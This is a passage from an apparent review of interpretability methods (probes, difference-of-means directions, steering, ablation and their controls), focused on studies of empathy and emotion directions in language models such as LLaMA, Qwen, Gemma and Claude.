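Probes that predict a number can fail more completely. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied linear regression. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, regression gives each direction the weight

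covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, often set to 0. A direction that the model uses might have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, for a weight of 0.25. A nearly constant direction with a variance of 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001 would get a weight of 10, and would dominate the probe. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

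Emneby and colleagues trained such probes to read people's birth years from LLaMA-2. The probe without a penalty fitted the data best, but replacing one person's value along its direction with another's had almost no effect on the decade the model predicted. A probe with a well-chosen penalty roughly halved the error. In a small transformer, the unpenalised probe was accurate even on new data, but its direction still had no causal effect. The theory does not cover logistic regression, but the experiments show that a probe's accuracy is not enough to establish that the model uses the probe's direction.

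### Measuring how well a direction separates texts

The dot product with a direction gives each text a score. Held-out accuracy is the share of texts on the correct side of a cut-off, counting only texts that played no part in finding the direction. For the four replies, the midpoint between the average scores along (1, 0) is 3, which puts only two replies on the correct side. (A real test would need new replies.)

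AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, counting ties as half. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a cut-off. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. There are four ways to pair one of the two empathic replies with one of the two neutral replies. The empathic reply scores higher in three of these pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

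Cohen's d is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation within the sets. Here it is (4 − 2) / 2.83 = 0.71. Because d has no upper limit, it can still differ between directions whose AUROC is close to 1. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d of 3 to 0.98.

### Steering and ablation

Besides steering, researchers can test a direction's effect on the output by ablation, which removes the activation's component along it:

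steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h · u)u

The number α sets the strength, and u is v scaled to length 1. In the example, u = (1, 0), so ablation turns both short replies into (0, 0) and both long ones into (0, 4). This removes the difference between empathic and neutral replies from the input to the later layers. It also removes some of the information about reply length, because the direction for reply length was not at right angles to u.

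Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and ablation tests whether removing it weakens the behaviour (necessity). A direction can pass one test and fail the other. If the model has a redundant representation of empathy, steering may increase empathy while ablation has no effect. If the replies already get the highest possible empathy rating, steering cannot raise it but ablation can lower it. Jisun (2026) took this limit into account when testing empathy directions in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*.

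Ablating the right direction may not remove every trace of a concept. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language where people use "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. After researchers removed the direction for number, the choice of verb would still show whether the subject was singular or plural. So if a probe can still detect a concept after ablation, that is weak evidence that the researchers removed the wrong direction.

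A third intervention, directional patching, replaces the activation's component along u with the one from another text. This keeps the component within its normal range, whereas steering with a large α may produce activations that no text would produce.

### The sentiment study

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, detected the concept of sentiment in language models and then tested its causal role. They used GPT-2 and Pythia, families of small, openly available models. They started with short film reviews made from a template, filling its adjective and verb slots with either positive or negative words. They recorded the models' activations at the adjective.

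They compared five ways of finding a direction. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, difference of means and logistic regression gave almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The least similar vectors, at 0.73, came from k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels, and distributed alignment search. Distributed alignment search uses the causal test to find a direction, adjusting it until patching along it changes the model's predictions as intended.

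To test the direction, Tigges and colleagues used it to score tokens in ordinary web text, then used GPT-4 to classify the most extreme ones in context. GPT-4's labels matched the direction's scores for 78 to 89 per cent of these tokens, depending on the method, though people checked the labels only briefly. The direction also responded to negation. In "You never fail", the score of "fail" was negative in the early layers and positive in later ones, so the score depended on context as well as the word itself.

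The causal tests gave stronger evidence, but their results depended heavily on the texts used. The next table shows how often patching reversed the prediction of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The real reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences that people rated for sentiment.

| Direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 54% |
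| Difference of means | 82% | 17% |
| Random | 0% | 1% |

The ablation test used real reviews that contained a comma and that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas cut accuracy by 18 percentage points, almost half the effect of removing it everywhere. The model had evidently stored a summary of the preceding phrase at the comma, which researchers would have missed if they had looked only at emotional words.

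The researchers also used the direction to steer the model. As they added larger negative multiples of it, the model's continuation of an enthusiastic review became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent. The direction passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity, but the effects were incomplete, so the model may also represent sentiment in other ways. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction might combine several narrower kinds of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explores this possibility with pairs of texts that describe the same event positively and negatively, while varying how the sentiment words are used.

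### Good scores for the wrong reason

Difference of means returns a direction for any two sets of texts whose average activations differ, whatever the reason for the difference. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined directions for evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put identical tasks into all 36 combinations. Directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when the tasks differed but the wording was the same, and 0.37 when the wording differed.

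The wording also changed whether scores rose or fell with model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and score was 0.94 for one combination and −0.82 for another. The texts used for scoring were also flawed, because a classifier that only counted their words could tell the two classes apart with an AUROC of 0.993. A high score on those texts is therefore poor evidence that models represent being tested, though these results don't show that models lack such a representation. Empathic and neutral replies that differ in tone or length would have the same problem.

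One remedy is to add texts in which the unwanted feature's correlation with the concept is reversed. In true statements about cities, words such as "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and inserting "not" makes the statement false but keeps the association. In *The Geometry of Truth*, adding negated statements raised the effect of the difference-of-means direction in the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.77 to 0.85. Combining statements about "larger than" with statements about "smaller than" lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, and the researchers could not explain the drop.

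Reporting only the best layer also inflates scores. If each of 32 layers had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 81 per cent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but researchers should still choose the layer using data separate from the test data.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also learn a task that the model never represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. No model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe can succeed only by recognising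 each word and memorising its label.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on randomly assigned labels. The neural network probe was slightly more accurate on parts of speech than the linear one, but it could learn almost any labelling of words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0.

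*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy there is to memorise each word's label. The objection affects how much a particular selectivity score means, but if a probe does well on random labels, its score on the real task may still come partly from memorisation.

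Difference of means needs a different control, because the direction is not computed from the texts that researchers later score. Noël kept the published pairs of texts and the rest of the procedure, but chose at random which member of each pair to subtract from the other. These directions should carry no information about evaluation. Their scores, measured as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, were 70 to 116 per cent of the published directions' scores.

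### Controls for steering

Researchers usually test a steering direction against a random direction of the same length, but this control is easy to beat because it is almost at right angles to any direction that matters. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared it with a harder control while steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. To build the harder control, they computed the difference for each pair of training texts, reversed about half of the differences at random and averaged the result. They also set the strength of every direction so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

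The real sentiment direction had a larger average effect than all 320 random directions. Four of the 320 directions made with reversed pairs had an even larger effect, so the real direction missed the strict significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Those four results are weak evidence against it, because reversing pairs does not reliably remove the concept. A quarter of the reversed-pair directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four with larger effects were all above 0.8. The comparison with ordinary random directions is only modest evidence for the real direction.

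### How reliable steering is

Steering that is too strong produces repetitive or meaningless text, which can still contain many words related to the concept. One simple check is the share of distinct tokens in the output, and Jisun treats a share below half as a sign of collapse. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). They combined the ratings as 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), which gives 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1. If any rating was 0, the combined score was 0, so a response rated 0 for fluency scored 0 however well it expressed the concept.

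Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods of steering two Gemma 2 models and measured losses in knowledge, reasoning and safety. Stronger steering generally caused more side effects. No method that changed activations was better than a written prompt at making the models express the concepts without also causing more side effects. This result matters more for controlling a model than for understanding one, because a prompt cannot test whether a particular direction has an effect.

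Average effects also hide large differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues steered two models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about traits and opinions. For each question, they measured how the gap between the two answers' scores changed as α increased. In several sets, steering moved the gap in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labeled A or B, even though they had balanced the labels in the training data. When they changed the prompts, the vectors often still worked, but on average less well.

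Braun looked for the cause in 36 such sets, using a LLaMA-2 model. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were well separated along their average difference. Researchers can calculate both properties before steering. The first property does not guarantee the second. In the example of the four replies, the short and long pairs have the same difference, (2, 0), but the two classes' scores along v still overlap. Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. Empathy could easily be such a case, because a direction averaged over its cognitive and affective parts may describe neither well.

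## What experiments on empathy directions have found

Between November 2025 and September 2026, three studies looked for empathy in language models by subtracting one average activation from another and using the difference to steer the model. One defined empathy as giving up a goal to help someone, and the other two defined it as something a supportive reply expresses.

### Giving up a goal to help

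Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, studied the willingness to turn away from an assigned goal to meet another person's need. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts about five game scenarios in which the goal and the need conflict. In one scenario, the player is collecting coins when someone nearby suffers harassment. Cadile instructed the models to put human wellbeing first in one text of each pair and efficiency first in the other.

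Cadile ran the texts through Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, a version of LLaMA 3.1 without safety training. Cadile used 35 pairs to find the direction and the other 15 pairs (30 texts) to test it, trying five layers in each model. At the best layer, AUROC was 1.00 in Phi-3-mini and Qwen and 0.996 in Dolphin. Across all models and layers, 14 of the 15 results were at least 0.96, so choosing the best layer made little difference.

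The random-direction control suggests that this was an easy test. In Phi-3-mini, 100 random directions had a mean AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, but their 95th percentile was 0.857. With 15 texts on each side, it would have been about 0.68 if the two kinds of text had not differed systematically. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so roughly one in ten separated the texts this well, counting those that scored the task-focused texts higher. The empathic and task-focused texts must have differed in ways that affected much of the activation. Cadile's direction did better than the random ones, but a nearly perfect score on such texts is weak evidence of a specific representation of empathy.

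Cadile also checked whether the direction merely responded to vocabulary, by replacing 41 words such as "empathy", "compassion" and "understanding" in the test texts, an average of 13.5 replacements per pair. In Phi-3-mini, the only model in this check, AUROC stayed at 1.00, and the gap between the two average scores fell only from 5.2 to 4.7. The direction can therefore separate the test texts without those words. But Cadile had computed it from training texts that still contained them, and the other half of each test pair still contained language about goals and efficiency. That language might be enough to tell the texts apart.

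Subtracting a model's activations on task-focused texts from its activations on empathic ones gives a direction that cannot distinguish more empathy from less task focus. Cadile raises the possibility that the direction measures an absence of task focus, after scoring 12 replies written by Phi-3-mini. All the scores were negative, and the more empathic replies scored closer to zero. The negative scores are weak evidence for this, because a component that all activations share could make every score negative, but the choice of texts makes it plausible.

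The same 12 replies cast doubt on whether the three models' directions measure the same thing. Scores along Phi-3-mini's direction had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of empathy, compared with −0.06 for Qwen's and 0.18 for Dolphin's. The Qwen and Dolphin directions classified only 5 and 7 of the 12 replies correctly. Cadile attributes the difference to each model representing empathy along different axes. Different axes need not prevent a comparison, since *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a linear map between models, fitted on neutral text, preserved 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of probes for truthfulness and sentiment. Different axes also cannot explain Cadile's result, because each direction scored activations from its own model. Either the Qwen and Dolphin directions captured something other than what the raters meant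 by empathy, or 12 replies were too few to measure the correlations reliably. A correlation of 0.18 from 12 replies is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

The steering results were much less uniform than the detection results.

| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Steering success | Success with a suicidal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 1.00 | 61.7% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 65.3% | 50% |
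| Dolphin | 0.996 | 94.4%, towards empathy only | 83–100% |

If success means that the reply changed in the intended direction, chance would give about 50 per cent. Phi-3-mini and Qwen were not far above that on average, and were at exactly 50 per cent in the scenario with a suicidal user. Cadile suggests that models may resist steering when safety is at stake. A simpler explanation is that the unsteered replies in this scenario were already highly empathic, which left little room for an increase. Dolphin's success rate covers only steering towards empathy. When Cadile steered it the other way, it produced empty replies, fragments of code or the word "move" repeated over and over.

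Cadile concludes from Dolphin's high AUROC that models can encode empathy without safety training, which would be consistent with learning it from ordinary text. The easy test also limits this conclusion, because Dolphin needed only to represent some difference between the two kinds of text to score well.

### The EPITOME scheme

A reply to someone in distress can be empathic without a sacrifice such as giving up points to help a stranger. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents EPITOME, a scheme that rates three things such a reply can express, each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The examples below are replies to a person about to have an anxiety attack.

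| What the reply expresses | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction: warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation: an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration: an attempt to learn more about them | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

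A reply that gives only advice or facts gets 0 on all three. Eight trained annotators labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network. Their average agreement was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Emotional reactions correspond to the affective side of empathy, and interpretations and explorations to the cognitive side, but the match is loose. For example, "I feel really sad for you" expresses concern, so a direction built from these labels may partly represent sympathy.

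### What remains after a surface-text control

Jisun used EPITOME to derive an affective direction from emotional reactions and a cognitive direction from interpretations, in LLaMA 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each direction, Jisun took 100 exchanges at level 2 and 100 at level 0, formatted them as conversations between a client and a counsellor, and recorded the activation at the last token before the model would write its reply.

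Empathic replies also differ from others in wording, so Jisun added a surface-text control. A separate, smaller model turned each text into a vector that summarised its content. A classifier used this vector to give the text a surface score for how much it looked like a level-2 example. Jisun then used regression to predict each text's score along the empathy direction from its surface score, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. If a text scored 3 along the direction and the prediction was 2.2, the remaining score would be 0.8.

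On exchanges not used to find the directions, Cohen's d was between 1.3 and 2.3 before the control. After it, d was 0.99 to 1.10 for the cognitive directions and 0.67 to 1.02 for the affective ones, so the directions still separated the exchanges, but far from perfectly. Cadile's result for Phi-3-mini corresponds to a d of about 3.9. The difference is probably due more to the texts than to the models, since people wrote Jisun's examples in ordinary online conversations, while language models wrote Cadile's under instructions to be empathic or efficient.

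The control may leave some differences in wording in the adjusted scores, because a single number can't capture them all. Subtracting what the summary vectors predict may also remove part of the concept, because those vectors reflect meaning as well as wording. Jisun applied the control only to measure detection and choose a layer. The steering vector was the original difference of means, so it still contained any surface differences.

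In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained probes on a small LLaMA 3.2 model to tell which of ten emotions a person was describing. The best probe was right 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A classifier that used only weighted word counts was right 54.6 per cent of the time, which gave it about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over guessing. Comparing a probe with word counts is therefore more informative than comparing it with chance.

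### How far steering changed the affective score

Jisun next added each direction while the models replied to 50 prompts, 40 from people in distress and 10 neutral. A retrained version of Sharma and colleagues' classifier scored every reply from 0 to 2. Two language models, GPT-4o and one from Moonshot AI, also rated the replies from 1 to 7.

To judge the size of any change, Jisun measured how much higher the classifier scored unsteered replies to people in distress than unsteered replies to neutral prompts. Adding the affective direction at the highest strength closed only part of this gap.

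| Model | Natural gap | Gain from steering | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.10 | 0.29 | 26% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 1.39 | 0.11 | 8% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 1.29 | 0.05 | 4% |

The result for Qwen is the most convincing. The score rose steadily with the strength of steering, and the gain was larger than that from any of the 12 random directions of the same length, which averaged 0.016. The cognitive direction did not raise the affective score, so the effect was not common to every direction derived from empathic texts. GPT-4o's ratings also rose, by 0.66 points between the strongest steering away from empathy and the strongest steering towards it. That is less than the one-point threshold Jisun had set for a practically significant change, and the other language model's ratings did not confirm the rise.

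In LLaMA, the gain appeared only at layer 10, where the direction separated the texts best before the surface-text control was applied. There was no gain at layer 5, where the direction separated them best after the control. In Gemma, tripling the strength didn't raise the gain above about 0.05, so insufficient strength doesn't explain the small effect.

A gap between detection and steering is common for other concepts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested truthfulness and sentiment, and the best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions close to the difference of means. All three empathy studies used the difference of means, so they had not simply chosen a direction suited to detection.

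### Why the cognitive effect could not be measured

Adding the cognitive direction did not visibly change any model's cognitive scores. Jisun does not rule out a small effect, because further checks suggested that the scores could not have shown one.

The classifier hardly distinguished degrees of understanding. In a test on 617 labelled examples, it never assigned the middle of the three levels for interpretations, which marks a weak interpretation, although 23 examples belonged there. It failed because the training data contained few weak interpretations. Of the 3,081 Reddit pairs that Sharma and colleagues labelled, 1,645 had no interpretation, 115 had a weak one and 1,321 had a strong one.

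Jisun also wrote 16 pairs of replies that were about equally warm, where only one reply in each pair identified the person's specific experience. The classifier scored that reply higher in 11 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. Agreement was also low for the two language models' cognitive ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between −0.02 and 0.44 for those ratings, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 for their affective ones.

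Ablation gave a clearer result in Gemma. When Jisun removed the cognitive direction from every layer and token, the classifier's average cognitive score fell from 0.31 to 0.11. That drop is about as large as the natural gap in Gemma's cognitive scores, which the classifier had been able to detect. The replies also became shorter, from 100 to 66 words on average. This accounted for most of the accompanying drop in GPT-4o's cognitive ratings, but not for the drop in the classifier's scores. The cognitive direction may therefore be necessary for some expressions of understanding in Gemma, though ablation could have changed the replies in other ways. For LLaMA and Qwen, Jisun used only 15 prompts, enough to rule out a large effect but not a small one.

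### Three directions that overlap

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, derived separate directions for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations in LLaMA 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They excluded posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm because models often give stock safety replies to them. For each direction, they compared activations at the last token of 100 replies that had the feature, at either level, and 100 that lacked it. They steered the models at every fourth layer. Adding each direction once at layer 15 raised the intended score in all three models.

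If all three directions were versions of one underlying empathy direction, their cosine similarities would be high. Most were negative.

| Pair of directions | LLaMA | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions and explorations | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Emotional reactions and interpretations | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| Explorations and interpretations | −0.45 | −0.46 | −0.53 |

These figures show that if we scaled the three directions to the same length and averaged them, the resulting "empathy direction" would mostly represent warmth and questions, and hardly represent understanding. In LLaMA, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.61 with emotional reactions, 0.49 with explorations and only 0.20 with interpretations. In both Qwen and Mistral, the similarity with interpretations is 0.17.

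The negative values partly reflect which labels occur together in the data. If replies with strong interpretations seldom ask questions, subtracting the averages will give an interpretation direction that partly represents asking fewer questions. Ha and colleagues tested this in LLaMA by choosing examples so that the other two labels were equally common on both sides of each comparison. The similarity between interpretations and emotional reactions weakened from −0.40 to −0.12, and between interpretations and explorations from −0.41 to −0.14. (The starting values differ slightly from those in the table because they come from a different sample of replies.) The directions are therefore closer to unrelated than to opposed. The angles also depend on the choice of dot product, as Park and colleagues' work implies, so the effects of steering are better evidence than the angles.

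Adding a direction for one kind of empathy also changed the scores for other kinds. In LLaMA, adding the exploration direction raised the exploration score by 0.57 but lowered the emotional reactions score by 0.23 and the interpretation score by 0.06. The changes had the same signs in the other two models and were mostly smaller, though Mistral's interpretation score fell further, by 0.11. Adding LLaMA's emotional reactions direction raised the emotional reactions score by 0.08 and lowered the interpretation score by 0.15, so the side effect was larger than the intended one. Jisun observed the same trade-off in LLaMA, where the affective direction raised the affective score by 0.11 and lowered the cognitive score by 0.22.

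The directions for explorations and emotional reactions are nearly at right angles, so overlap between directions can't explain all of this. Ha and colleagues suggest that a reply has limited space, so a question takes the place of a sentence of sympathy. Matching the labels reduced this side effect in LLaMA from −0.12 to −0.05, so the choice of examples also contributed.

Written instructions were no more selective than steering. When Ha and colleagues asked the models to reflect the person's situation, show understanding and ask a question, the exploration score rose by more than 1 point in every model, but the interpretation score did not rise by more than 0.1 in any. Asking for a warm acknowledgement of the person's feelings raised LLaMA's score for emotional reactions from 0.94 to 1.39. This gain was much larger than the gain from steering, although the two experiments presented the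 posts to the model in different formats.

### What changes when a model plays a character

Prompts that don't mention empathy can also change how empathic a model is. Ha and colleagues put a line such as "You are a cynical person" before each post and compared the results with "You are a person". The cynical persona lowered the score for emotional reactions by 0.39 to 0.74, depending on the model. Other personas had less consistent effects. "Black person" raised LLaMA's interpretation score by 0.48, but lowered Qwen's by 0.06 and raised Mistral's by 0.05.

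For each persona, the researchers averaged the change in the layer-15 activations and measured how much of it lay in the space spanned by the three empathy directions. On average, 2.6 to 3.1 per cent of the change's squared length lay in this space. This is more than the 0.1 per cent or less expected from three random directions, but it corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.17 between the change and the nearest vector in the space.

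The 3 per cent is a share of everything a persona changes, including vocabulary, opinions and style, so it does not show how much of the personas' effect on empathy the directions explain. A small component can also have a large influence on the output, as the experiments with token directions in Claude showed. Comparing the scores with movement along the direction for emotional reactions is more informative. In LLaMA and Mistral, steering moved both together, while many personas changed the score with little movement along the direction. This suggests that the models can become warmer or colder in ways that the three directions do not capture.

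### Why two measures of understanding disagree

Jisun detected no effect of cognitive steering, but Ha and colleagues measured large increases in interpretation with their classifier. They also had GPT-5-mini score the same replies using the EPITOME instructions, and steering barely changed its scores. The table gives the average interpretation scores, out of 2, before steering and after adding twice the interpretation direction.

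| Model | Classifier | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.46 → 1.54 | 1.88 → 1.94 |
| Qwen | 0.16 → 0.63 | 1.78 → 1.77 |
| Mistral | 0.24 → 1.60 | 1.75 → 1.90 |

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different interventions. Jisun read activations just before the model would reply, while Ha and colleagues read them at the end of a human-written reply. The layers and the scale of the steering also differed, so one vector could easily change the classifier's score even though the other did not. Jisun's checks show that the classifier can miss small changes in understanding, so an unchanged score is uninformative, but the score could still rise by a large amount.

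The rise shows that the replies changed in a way the classifier detects. Damaged text probably doesn't explain it, since this steering made LLaMA only slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. But Ha and colleagues report that their interpretation classifier also behaved as if it had only levels 0 and 2, so a small change in a reply can raise its score by the full 2 points. In one example, a person had written about stopping to lie on the grass and enjoying it. Mistral's unsteered reply got 0. The steered reply expressed agreement, added general remarks about the calming effects of nature and got 2, although it contained little about what the person had felt.

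GPT-5-mini, by contrast, gave the unsteered replies nearly full marks, so LLaMA's average could rise by at most 0.13 and Mistral's by 0.25. Both rose by about half the possible amount. Qwen's average could have risen by 0.23 but did not rise at all. The scoring ceiling can therefore explain why the increases for LLaMA and Mistral were small, but not why Qwen had none.

The larger disagreement is over the unsteered replies. The classifier's average score for LLaMA's replies was close to the bottom of the scale, and GPT-5-mini's was close to the top. The instructions count both a paraphrase of the person's experience and an account of a similar experience of one's own as strong interpretations. Chatbots paraphrase readily, but describing an experience of one's own is natural only for the volunteers on Reddit. The classifier was trained on volunteers' replies, so it may have learned to give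 higher scores to their style. If so, steering may have made the models write more like forum users without changing how well they understood the person. Experts would have to rate the replies to settle this.

Another reason to doubt that the classifier measures understanding is that it may make little use of the message being answered. Warmth may be visible in the reply alone, but "this must be terrifying" shows understanding only if the other person is likely to be terrified. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites earlier research in which models that classified empathy tended not to use what the other person had written. Jisun found something similar for the affective score. Replacing every client's message with the same placeholder hardly changed how well the classifier separated replies to people in distress from replies to neutral prompts.

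### One empathy direction or several

The evidence is against a single "empathy direction". Even within one scheme and one model, the directions for warmth, understanding and curiosity are not close to one another, and adding one can lower the scores for the others. Jisun's two directions were almost at right angles in LLaMA and substantially opposed in Gemma. Cadile's direction comes from comparing a different kind of text and could be unrelated to any of these. Cadile, Jisun, and Ha and colleagues all used Qwen2.5-7B, so researchers could compare their directions within that model at a common layer.

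The label "affective empathy" is also ambiguous. Jisun uses it to mean expressing warmth or concern, while Bollepally and colleagues use it to mean producing an appropriate response to someone's emotion. Bollepally and colleagues measured how closely the model's activations matched the user's emotion, and found that the average cosine similarity fell from 0.24 for the user's message to 0.13 for the model's reply. It fell most when the user was furious, and rose when the user was grateful. A reply that matched a furious user's emotion would be furious too, which is closer to emotional contagion than to what either study calls empathy. Ranking replies by shared feeling can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by support.

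These results do not rule out a more general representation of empathy. Difference of means finds one direction for each set of examples, so researchers who divide empathy into three kinds will get three directions. A common component could exist in another layer, or in a form that isn't a direction. The studies support only the claim that models represent several differences between more and less empathic texts, and that some of these differences affect what the models write.

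### What readers would notice

None of the three studies showed that steering along its directions produces replies people find more empathic. Ha and colleagues collected no human ratings of the steered replies. Jisun recruited six volunteers and first tested whether they could identify the warmer of two replies written to differ in warmth. They chose correctly 23 times out of 42, close to chance, and did no better with pairs written to differ in understanding. When comparing steered and unsteered replies, they preferred the steered version 13 times and the unsteered version 16 times, and judged the two the same 19 times. These results are uninformative because the volunteers could not reliably tell the test pairs apart. They may have been poor judges, or the pairs may have differed less than Jisun intended.

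Automated scores can also be circular. Jisun and Ha and colleagues built their directions from EPITOME labels, then scored the steered replies with classifiers trained on EPITOME labels. If annotators tended to label emotional phrases as empathetic, both the direction and the classifier would reflect that tendency. Steering would then raise the score by adding emotional phrases, whether or not a reader felt better understood.

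Using language models as judges avoids this particular circularity, and they can judge empathy well. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared them with experts and crowdworkers and found them generally reliable where the experts agreed. Experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour and less about subjective qualities. This suggests that a judge's score for whether a reply asks a question is more reliable than its score for whether the reply shows understanding. Jisun also cites research in which such judges rated mental-health replies higher than licensed experts did and missed safety problems.

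More targeted steering might have effects that people can perceive. Jisun cites a 2025 experiment by Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo in which steering a model at selected places worked better than steering it globally, and human raters judged the result favourably. But raters are not the people seeking help, and Sharma and colleagues point out that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy the person seeking help perceives. They also note that asking people in distress to rate replies is difficult and carries ethical risks.

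## How emotion concepts are arranged in clusters, axes and sparse features

Showing how a model relates empathy to kindness, gratitude or grief requires vectors for many emotions, all computed in the same way. The empathy studies give no vectors for those other concepts, because each study compared texts with more of some kind of empathy to texts with less.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues computed such a set for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it includes "empathetic", "sympathetic" and "compassionate". For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence or a chef who gets a harsh review, for a total of about 205,000 stories. They told Claude to show the character's emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, thoughts and dialogue, without using the emotion word or any direct synonym. They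 then read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the stories conveyed the emotion.

They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. This gave an average m(e) for each emotion e. From each of these they subtracted the average over all the emotions:

v(e) = m(e) − (1/171) Σ m

Every emotion had stories on the same 100 topics, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of topic. It also removes whatever all the emotional stories have in common, so the vector for "empathetic" represents how stories about empathetic characters differ from stories about emotional characters in general. Cadile's and Jisun's directions came from comparing texts with and without empathy, so there is no reason to expect them to match this vector.

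The last step removed variation unrelated to emotion from the emotion vectors. Claude wrote dialogues with no emotional content, about programming, history and other everyday tasks, and the researchers found the principal components of the activations on these dialogues. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. The researchers kept enough components to account for half the variance, then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them, using the same formula as for ablation. The main findings were similar without this step.

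### Where the empathy words fall

The researchers sorted the vectors into groups with k-means. This algorithm starts with k points as centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers tried several values of k, the number of groups, and published the result for ten. Claude then named the groups.

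| Cluster | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | cheerful, excited, happy |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, patient, safe |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | empathetic, kind, relieved |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, smug, vengeful |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, indifferent, tired |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
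| Hostile Anger | 25 | angry, insulted, skeptical |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | afraid, sensitive, surprised |
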